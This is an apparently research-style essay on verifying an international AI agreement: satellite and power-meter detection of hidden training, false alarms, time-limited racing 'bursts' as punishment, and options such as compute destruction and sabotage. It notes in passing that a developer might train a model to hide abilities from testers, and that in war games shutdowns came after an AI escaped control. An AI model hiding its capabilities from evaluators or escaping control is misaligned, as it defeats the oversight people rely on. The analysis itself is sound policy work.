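Satellite images can reveal large data centres, and Epoch AI looks for their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and has ordinary air conditioning. If a state actively hid its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

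Electricity use is another clue, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. A state could also avoid the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Finding a site does not reveal what it is for, either. Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it.

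To detect small hidden sites, the powers would depend mainly on spies, leaks and whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates such intelligence as highly feasible within a year, but intelligence can be feasible to gather and still be inaccurate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain research and ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

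Capability tests could show that a declared system was too powerful, but not that a secret one existed. A developer might also train a system to hide some of its abilities from the testers.

Nobody appears to have estimated false-alarm rates for chip counts, searches for hidden sites, on-site inspections, capability tests or intelligence reports when used to police an AI agreement. Without those rates, nobody can calculate how long a temporary race would have to last.

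### What the instruments can do

The best measurements of detection are for data centres that inspectors already know about. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded its current during permitted work, such as answering users' requests. A program then flagged any current that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

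At that rate, a single chip would produce about 500 false alarms in six months, and a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about five million. The true rate could be higher or lower. The chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours, and the half-hour of ordinary AI work produced no alarms but was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour. Undeclared work unrelated to AI also set off the alarm. Kimpson proposes treating an alarm only as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

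The sensor can also fail without inspectors noticing. If an operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording its permitted work, the program could learn to accept training as normal. In one test, adding training to about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm's threshold completely hid the best-disguised run.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a cheaper method, which uses a single power meter for a whole data centre. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes their power use rise and fall. A detection program caught at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise in the study, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the program still caught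 at least 87% of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise also roughly doubled to quadrupled the computing needed to reach the same result.

Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate is high for an agreement that lasts years. If the meter's errors on different days are unrelated, one data centre tested daily has about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm in six months, and ten have about an 84% chance. If each alarm led straight to a burst, no length of burst would deter cheating at ten data centres in the running example, even if the meter detected all cheating.

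A second test solves most of this problem. If the powers acted only when the same data centre failed on two days in a row, the chance of a false alarm at any of the ten sites over six months would fall to about 0.2%. But some errors would repeat, because other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause a false reading every day. Inspectors would have to visit the site to identify the cause.

### How detection changes the length of a burst

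The table gives the shortest temporary race that deters cheating under different detection systems. It uses the formula for a cartel's price wars and keeps δ at 0.9.

| Chance of a false alarm (p) | Chance of catching a cheat (q) | Shortest burst that deters | Time spent racing if nobody cheats | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 years | 33% | 14.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | One year | 17% | 17.1 |
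| 0.1 | 0.9 | Six months | 9% | 18.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | One year | 9% | 18.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Two years | 44% | 12.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Three years | 60% | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | None | – | – |

With p at 0.1, raising q from 0.3 to 0.9 shortens the burst from two and a half years to six months. AI advances so fast that a burst of two and a half years would hardly be temporary.

Doubling the false-alarm rate p from 0.1 to 0.2 more than doubles the share of time the powers spend racing, from 17% to 44%. Bursts start twice as often, and each must last twice as long to deter cheating. They must be longer partly because an alarm is already fairly likely without cheating, so cheating raises the chance of one by less. False alarms also make the agreement worth less by interrupting it, so a power loses less when a burst suspends it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3, even an endless race does not deter cheating.

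### Why it can pay to wait for more news

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that cooperation can become harder if the powers react to evidence as soon as they get it. The paper compared three changes: a lower interest rate, which makes players care more about the future; shorter periods between chances to change course; and faster reporting. All three have the same effect if players see each other's actions exactly. If they see only noisy signals, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but the other two changes harm it when the interest rate is already low.

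The reason is clearest when the evidence is good news. Suppose inspectors issue a reassuring report whenever they complete a full set of checks without finding anything suspicious. The reports arrive at random, averaging 2.3 in six months if both powers comply and 0.7 if one cheats. The chance of six months without a report is then 10% if both comply and 50% if one cheats, the same as the chances of an alarm in the running example.

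Suppose the powers race after any month without a report. The chance of such a month is 68% if both comply and 89% if one cheats. Such a month is therefore very weak evidence of cheating, and most punishments would follow months in which nobody had cheated.

A power that cheats for one month gains a sixth of a point and makes an interval without reports 1.31 times as likely, however long the interval between reviews is. To deter this, the chance of such an interval when both powers comply, multiplied by the harm from the punishment, must be at least (1/6)/0.31, or 0.54 points. This product is also what two compliant powers expect to lose from false alarms at each review. Because the minimum is the same for any interval, they can avoid most of the total loss by reviewing the evidence less often.

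| Time between reviews | Expected loss from false alarms, per six months | What restraint is worth, per six months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.25 | Less than racing |
| Two months | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| Three months | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Six months | 0.54 | 1.46 |

These figures ignore discounting between reviews. With monthly reviews, the losses exceed the 2 points that restraint is worth, so cooperation collapses. Holding reviews every six months instead, with the same inspectors and reports, sustains cooperation.

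This works only if the inspectors keep their reports sealed until the review. A power that saw a reassuring report in the first month would know that no race could follow, so it could cheat safely for the other five months.

The powers cannot delay indefinitely either. If both complied, only 1% of years would pass without a report. To deter a month of cheating, the punishment after such a year would have to take more than 50 points from each power, but even perfect restraint for ever is worth only 20. So they would also have to punish after years with only one report, which would bring back some of the false alarms.

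Delay matters less when the evidence is bad news, such as the discovery of a secret data centre. Suppose such discoveries arrive at random, and the chance of at least one in six months is again 10% without cheating and 50% with it. If the powers reacted every month, restraint would be worth 1.81 per six months, slightly more than the 1.75 it would be worth if they reacted every six months. Very patient powers could still do better by waiting to see whether discoveries accumulated. But the powers could reasonably act at once on a rare and damning discovery and save ambiguous readings for a review.

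### How long can cheating stay hidden?

In the model behind the reassuring reports, a side that cheats gains the same amount each month it goes undetected. With AI, early cheating might also speed up later progress or create a lasting lead. Two recent models deal with how quickly the other side must detect cheating in those cases.

Fudenberg and Koh extend their model of racing and pacing to systems that a firm develops internally and deploys after a fixed lag, L. A firm can therefore race unseen for time L before its rival responds. If safety advances at speed g, the cheating firm gains a lead of (1 − g)L. The lead is permanent because both firms race at the same top speed from then on.

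When the danger of racing is low, firms will not keep to a safe pace, however quickly racing is detected. When the danger is high, they can keep to a safe pace however long detection takes, because even undetected racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile. When the danger is intermediate, they can do so only if the detection lag is no longer than a maximum, L*. At L*, racing in secret and then openly is worth exactly as much to a firm as keeping to the safe pace forever.

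The maximum lag depends very strongly on the risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety. The table varies this risk, applying their formula to the numbers used earlier for a one-year burst and assuming that the risk is the same however far ahead AI is.

| Risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5% a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
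| 3.8% a year | Seven months |
| 4.1% a year | 15 months |
| 4.8% a year | Almost three years |
| 6.8% a year or more | No limit |

The figures are illustrative, but a small disagreement about the danger could change the answer from months to years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work.

The powers would also need to learn quickly when a race had stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can never restart once they stop, and each learns of the other's stop only after a random delay. If delays tend to be very long, both firms may race until disaster, because neither expects the other to respond in time if it stops. Shorter delays can rule this out, but they also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. This is another reason to have inspectors confirm, on the day a burst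 ends, that both sides have stopped.

### A response window that shrinks

*Agreements Have a Clock* measures a paused leader's response window by how long a follower that secretly resumed development would need to catch up. The leader can still respond usefully until then. As computing power grows, the window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

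The paper then works out when monitoring can keep such an agreement alive:

1. A power gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and escapes detection, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts the race. Cheating does not pay if the chance of timely detection is at least 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.
2. Detection happens at random, at a rate of m per month. The chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ, so m × w must be at least 0.383. If the window halves, the inspectors must work twice as intensively.
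3. Monitoring at rate m costs each power 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about one detection every 18 months.
4. At that rate, the window must last at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. This is the critical window.

After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's window has shrunk to 6.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either power.

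| Monitoring cost | Critical window | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Baseline | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Twice the baseline | 13.8 months | Never |

Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting, because the critical window becomes longer than the 12 months available on the first day. Halving it keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8. By then, the follower would need more time to catch up than remains in the planned three-year pause, so the model no longer applies.

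Slow decisions also shorten the window. The last possible date would move from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the leader needed one month to restart after finding a violation, and to month 10.9 if it needed two. Closely matched powers have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could start only if monitoring were cheaper. In the paper's more dangerous scenario, where the threat to restart is not believable at first, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

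All these dates depend on assumed payoffs and costs, so the direction of each change is more reliable than the exact month. The standard of detection is also low, since a 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable. A power that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would require each power to spend more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

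The model assumes that every finding of cheating is true, and leaving out false alarms is its most important omission for bursts. In the running example, if an alarm caught 32% of cheating and never sounded falsely, the burst would need to last one year. If the alarm also sounded in a tenth of periods without cheating, the burst would need to last two years.

### Waiting while the window closes

Sealed reviews every six months could keep the agreement from failing because of weak evidence, but a power that began cheating just after one review would have six months before anyone could respond. The table compares that delay with the follower's response window.

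| Months into the pause | Response window | Time left to respond after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | None |

After two years, the cheat would catch up before the review took place. Reviewing every three months would leave 2.7 months to respond, but it would reduce the value of restraint from 1.46 to 0.92 in the example with reassuring reports. Monthly reviews would leave the most time to respond but would destroy the agreement. If computing power keeps growing, the powers will therefore need better evidence each year to stay in the same position.

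This conflict is less serious in a data centre that inspectors already monitor, where a second day of readings or a visit could turn a weak alarm into much stronger evidence and use up very little of the window. It is more serious at a hidden site, because six more months of satellite images may reveal nothing new about a small building with ordinary air conditioning. The powers might then have to choose between racing on the word of a single informant and waiting until a race could no longer help.

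## How could a burst be limited, and what could replace it?

The powers could stop a burst on a set date, after each has used a set amount of training compute (the arithmetic operations performed to train AI), at a set level of AI capability, or when the injured side has caught up. The choice matters because AI may advance much further in one six-month race than in another.

### A date on the calendar

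An end date limits how long the powers race but not how far AI advances in that time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of leading models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR tested mostly software tasks, and the best public models reached about 27 hours. If the same pace held during a burst, it would have these effects.

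| Length of burst | Growth in time horizon | New time horizon, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| One year | 10 times | 270 hours |
| Two years | 100 times | 2,700 hours |

The one-year burst in the running example would thus take AI from tasks of about three working days to tasks of about seven working weeks. This is only an extrapolation, and a longer time horizon does not translate directly into more danger. Small errors in the assumed pace can also change the result greatly. If stored-up computing power halved the doubling time, a one-year burst would multiply the time horizon by 100 instead of 10.

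A fixed end date is hard to dispute and is the easiest limit to check, because inspectors only have to confirm that training has stopped. The main way to exploit it is to prepare early. A power that plans to cheat knows that a race may follow, so it can have chips, data and untested methods ready for the first day. Near the end, either side could also start a large training run that it cannot finish in time and then ask for a few more weeks. The agreement would therefore have to state in advance what happens to half-trained systems, for example that inspectors seal them.

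### A quota of training compute

If a quota limits the number of operations, the burst gets shorter as computing power grows. Suppose each power may use 10²⁶ operations during a burst, 100 times the largest training run that the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would allow. A power with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their maximum speed, would use up the quota in about a month. With a million chips, it would take three days.

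Inspectors could estimate total computing use from chip counts and electricity meters at declared sites, but not at hidden ones. A power could also record training as ordinary service to customers, or run experiments at a hidden site and save its quota for the final training run.

The larger problem is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including ones that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations per training run. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A quota that sounds strict could therefore be enough to train a new frontier model. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) similarly says that much of the recent acceleration in AI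 research seems to come from efficiency, which a limit on compute does not capture. Two powers could work out efficient methods on paper during years of restraint, then use them all in the next burst.

A small quota may also fail to deter. If both sides in the running example used their quotas in a month and then returned to restraint, each would lose about 0.3, far below the 2.78 that deterrence requires. They could spread the same quota over a year, but a slow and fairly safe race might not hurt enough either.

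### A level of capability

A capability limit comes closest to limiting what makes a race dangerous. In late 2026, leaders of AI companies proposed several yardsticks for slowing AI development. They meant these for ordinary times, not as rules for punishment, but a burst would need a similar yardstick.

One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman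 took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The proposal's limits are meant to evolve. In a commentary on it, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since the proposal makes each step depend on safeguards. But a movable limit would be a serious flaw in a burst, because a power that was gaining ground would press to raise it.

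Nobody could know in advance how long a race to a fixed perplexity would last. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) examines OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A burst that ended after a fall of 0.022 would have lasted about a year at the old pace but only about seven weeks at the new one. Seven weeks is far too short to deter cheating in the running example.

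Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A perplexity limit would push developers to put more effort into the next stage, reinforcement learning, which trains the model on tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. In a burst, a power could stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, without ever ending the race.

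Two rival powers would also need a sample of text that neither could train on. They could use a wider set of tests, and each side could keep some of its own tests secret, but hidden abilities would remain a problem. Inspectors would also need access to unreleased systems. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, and the latest scored well above the company's best public model.

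Even with a perfect measure, each limit would work only once. After the first burst, both powers could be at that limit, so the next burst would need a higher one.

### When the injured side has caught up

A catch-up race limits the cheat's lead only if inspectors can measure that lead. But both sides would want to look weaker than they are. The cheat would hide part of its lead from inspectors so that its rival had to stop early, and the rival would hide part of its progress so that it could continue.

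| What ends the burst | What it limits | How inspectors could check it | How a power could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Time | Confirm that training has stopped | Prepare in advance, or start runs that need an extension |
| A compute quota | Large training runs | Count chips and read power meters | Save up efficient methods, use hidden chips or disguise training |
| A capability level | The frontier | Test released and internal systems | Hide abilities, or improve what the tests miss |
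| Catching up | The cheat's lead | Compare both sides' best systems | Understate its own progress |

The powers could combine these rules, for example by stopping on a set date or at a set capability level, whichever came first. The date would prevent endless argument about tests, and the capability level would protect against unexpectedly fast progress. But a race that stopped early would punish less, so it would do less to deter cheating by a power that expected to reach the level quickly.

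### A wait between generations

The powers could also slow a burst while it was under way. Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. He recommended waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Amodei said the company might lengthen it over time.

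Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that runaway self-improvement would take six generations of models. With one wait per generation, 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

Even if training took no time, a new model could take over AI research at most four times in a one-year burst with a 90-day wait, compared with 26 times with a 14-day wait. The powers would still lose a year of restraint, but with less risk of a sudden leap.

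To enforce the wait, inspectors would have to see which models a company's researchers use every day. Amodei wants evaluators to have access like that of AI company employees, but governments would hesitate to give a rival's inspectors such access during a race. A company could also split one large improvement into several small ones and argue that no single model was much stronger than the last.

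### Who declares the start and the end?

The accused power can block the punishment if both powers must agree that an alarm has sounded. But if either can declare an alarm alone, a power that expects to win a race can use a weak suspicion as an excuse to start one.

The naval treaties of the 1930s left this judgement to each country. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept these limits, so the treaty included an "escalator clause". If one of the three thought that an outsider's new warships threatened its security, it could exceed its limit after telling the others how much it would add and why. The other two could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship.

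Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. This was a modest step, since it added no new ships and the treaty expired at the end of that year.

The next use of an escalator clause went much further. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty, after Japan had walked out of the talks. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. The gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. The tonnage limit could be raised under an escalator clause, which required notice and consultation.

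By early 1938 the three governments suspected that Japan was building larger battleships. When asked, Japan declined to assure them that it was not. At the end of March the United States and Britain invoked the clause, and on 30 June the three parties raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Their suspicion was correct, but they had underestimated Japan, which in November 1937 had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

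The United States designed its Iowa-class battleships to the new limit. The parties had set no date for returning to 35,000 tons, and each escalation became the new limit until the outbreak of war in 1939 ended the limits altogether. The clauses kept the remaining parties together for a while, because a country could respond to an outsider without leaving the treaty. But they did not bring Japan back, and they were never meant to punish a member.

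An AI agreement could keep the useful parts of this procedure, which are the public notice, the stated reasons and the ceiling on each increase. But after a year of restraint, three months of consultation would use up more than a third of the 8.6 months in which a leader could still respond to a secret advance. The agreement could instead give a joint inspection body a few weeks to decide whether the evidence met a written standard.

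The burst should end automatically unless both powers vote to extend it, so that a power that is winning cannot prolong it by refusing to agree to stop. The naval treaties had the opposite default, keeping the higher limit in force unless everyone agreed to lower it.

### Destroying the cheat's computers

The main threat in Plan A is to take capability away rather than add to it. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep working. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the other's new data centres. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

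It is meant to undo the build-up of computing power that would otherwise make a later race far faster. In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A author Daniel Kokotajlo explains that destruction should be less likely to start a war than missile strikes near the rival's cities, because the sites are remote. Forethought raises three objections.

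**Detection may be too slow.** With so much computing power available, a cheat might finish its secret project in a few days. It could also copy its models and methods to another site just before the attack, which would give it a head start when both sides rebuilt. Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish records of their research as it happens, so that rivals and outside experts could spot a dangerous project at once instead of waiting for a monthly audit. This would help at honest sites, but Forethought worries that a cheat would corrupt the monitoring system first, perhaps with the help of millions of expert-level AIs.

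**Destruction may be too slow.** A country that broke the agreement could send troops to defend its data centres or secretly disable the chips' shutdown mechanism. Plan A uses both physical destruction and chip shutdown in case one fails, and Forethought suggests keeping the data centre owner's armed forces out of the country that hosts it. A third AI power would complicate this, because China might have to rely on the United States to destroy a European data centre, or the United States might have to rely on China.

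**The victim may be unwilling to destroy the cheater's data centres.** Forethought considers this the most serious problem. If the United States cheated, China could join the race and keep its data centres, or destroy the American ones and lose its own in return. It might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. The destruction would not improve China's chances in the race that followed. Each country would still have some older chips in storage, and with those China would have about a tenth of America's computing power, down from about half.

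A threat to destroy the data centres is weaker when the power making it would lose more by carrying it out. Suppose a power would lose half of everything it values if it lost its data centres, and might lose everything if it failed to stop the cheat. It would destroy the data centres only if it thought the chance of losing everything was above 50%. If AI grew to account for 80% of what it valued, that chance would have to be above 80%.

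Kokotajlo replies that the losses are intentional. If destruction caused only small losses, governments would threaten it in every quarrel over tariffs. He says they should use it only to prevent something even worse and settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. But he concedes that if a new president pressed ahead with a project that looked probably safe, other countries might be "too chicken to blow up the data centres". He argues that the world would still be better off than without an agreement, since it would have had several more years to prepare.

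The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games in which people play governments and AI companies. The players representing the United States and China often agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually after an AI had escaped control. Games with volunteers are weak evidence about real governments, but these suggest that governments may agree to a shutdown too late.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A describes how the powers could destroy each other's computers but not how they would settle a dispute before that point. Radar can detect an incoming missile, but experts may never agree that an AI project has become dangerous. A power whose economy depended less on AI might even start the destruction to gain an advantage. A member of the Plan A team replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome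 a better procedure, and considered even the loose version better than no agreement.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would solve the problem of willingness but make false alarms disastrous. Two powers that never cheated would have about a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years with the running example's alarm, and about a 33% chance with the stricter one. Bringing the chance below 1% would require fewer than one false alarm in about 4,000 six-month periods.

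**Switching chips off temporarily.** As a milder punishment, each power could also withhold the coded messages for, say, three months and then resume sending them. Kokotajlo describes the messages only as a kill switch, so this would be an extension of Plan A. A temporary shut-off would fit the theory of short punishments better than a race does, because it has a clear end and does not advance frontier AI. The threat would also be fairly credible, since a power whose own chips had been shut off would have little reason to keep its rival's running.

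Hidden chips would not need the messages, however, so a cheat with a secret data centre might lose its public AI services but keep its forbidden project. Kokotajlo estimates that only about 1% of useful computing power would escape the agreement, too little for a secret project to overtake the open ones within a few years. But if the open projects were all shut off, only the secret one would keep advancing. A shut-off would therefore have to be short, and hospitals and power grids that relied on AI would need an exemption.

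### Sabotage, sanctions and force

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a strategy proposed in 2025, needs no agreement. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project by secretly degrading its training runs or, in the extreme, by attacking its data centres. The damage falls mainly on the suspect, so the attacker has less reason to forgive than if it had to punish with a burst. But the suspect may retaliate, and a government whose training runs are failing may not know whether it is being punished or has made a mistake. Secret sabotage is therefore a poor way to signal when a punishment starts and ends.

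The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, would have countries escalate in steps. Outside emergencies, they would first try measures such as trade restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or destroy facilities that were helping to build superintelligence, even in countries that had not signed. Escalating in steps would give a wrongly accused state time to clear itself, but a fast project might be finished before the sanctions had much effect.

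The table compares these punishments with a one-year burst. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried any of them in an AI agreement.

| Punishment | Severity | Credibility | Reversibility | Harm after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year burst | Enough to deter in the running example | Good while racing is fairly safe, poor once it is not | Poor, because both sides keep what they learn | A year without restraint, a higher frontier and some risk of catastrophe |
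| Temporary chip shut-off | High for declared data centres, low for hidden ones | Fairly good if short | Good | Months of economic loss for both |
| Compute destruction | Extreme | Doubtful unless the danger looks overwhelming | Poor, because rebuilding takes years | Ruin of both AI industries and a risk of war |
| Sabotage | Varies, and falls mainly on the suspect | Good for secret interference, weaker for open attacks | Good for a damaged training run, poor for an attack | An unprovoked attack and possible retaliation |
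| Sanctions, then force | Low at first, then high | Good for sanctions, weaker for force | Good until force begins | Small if the mistake comes to light early |

A burst is the only one of these punishments that a power can carry out entirely at home, without access to its rival's chips, a willing host country or a successful attack. That makes it easier to set up than compute destruction, but it is also the only punishment in the table that works by advancing the technology the agreement is meant to restrain. This problem would be especially serious under Plan A, because by the mid-2030s the stored-up computing power could turn even a one-month burst into a full race to superintelligence.
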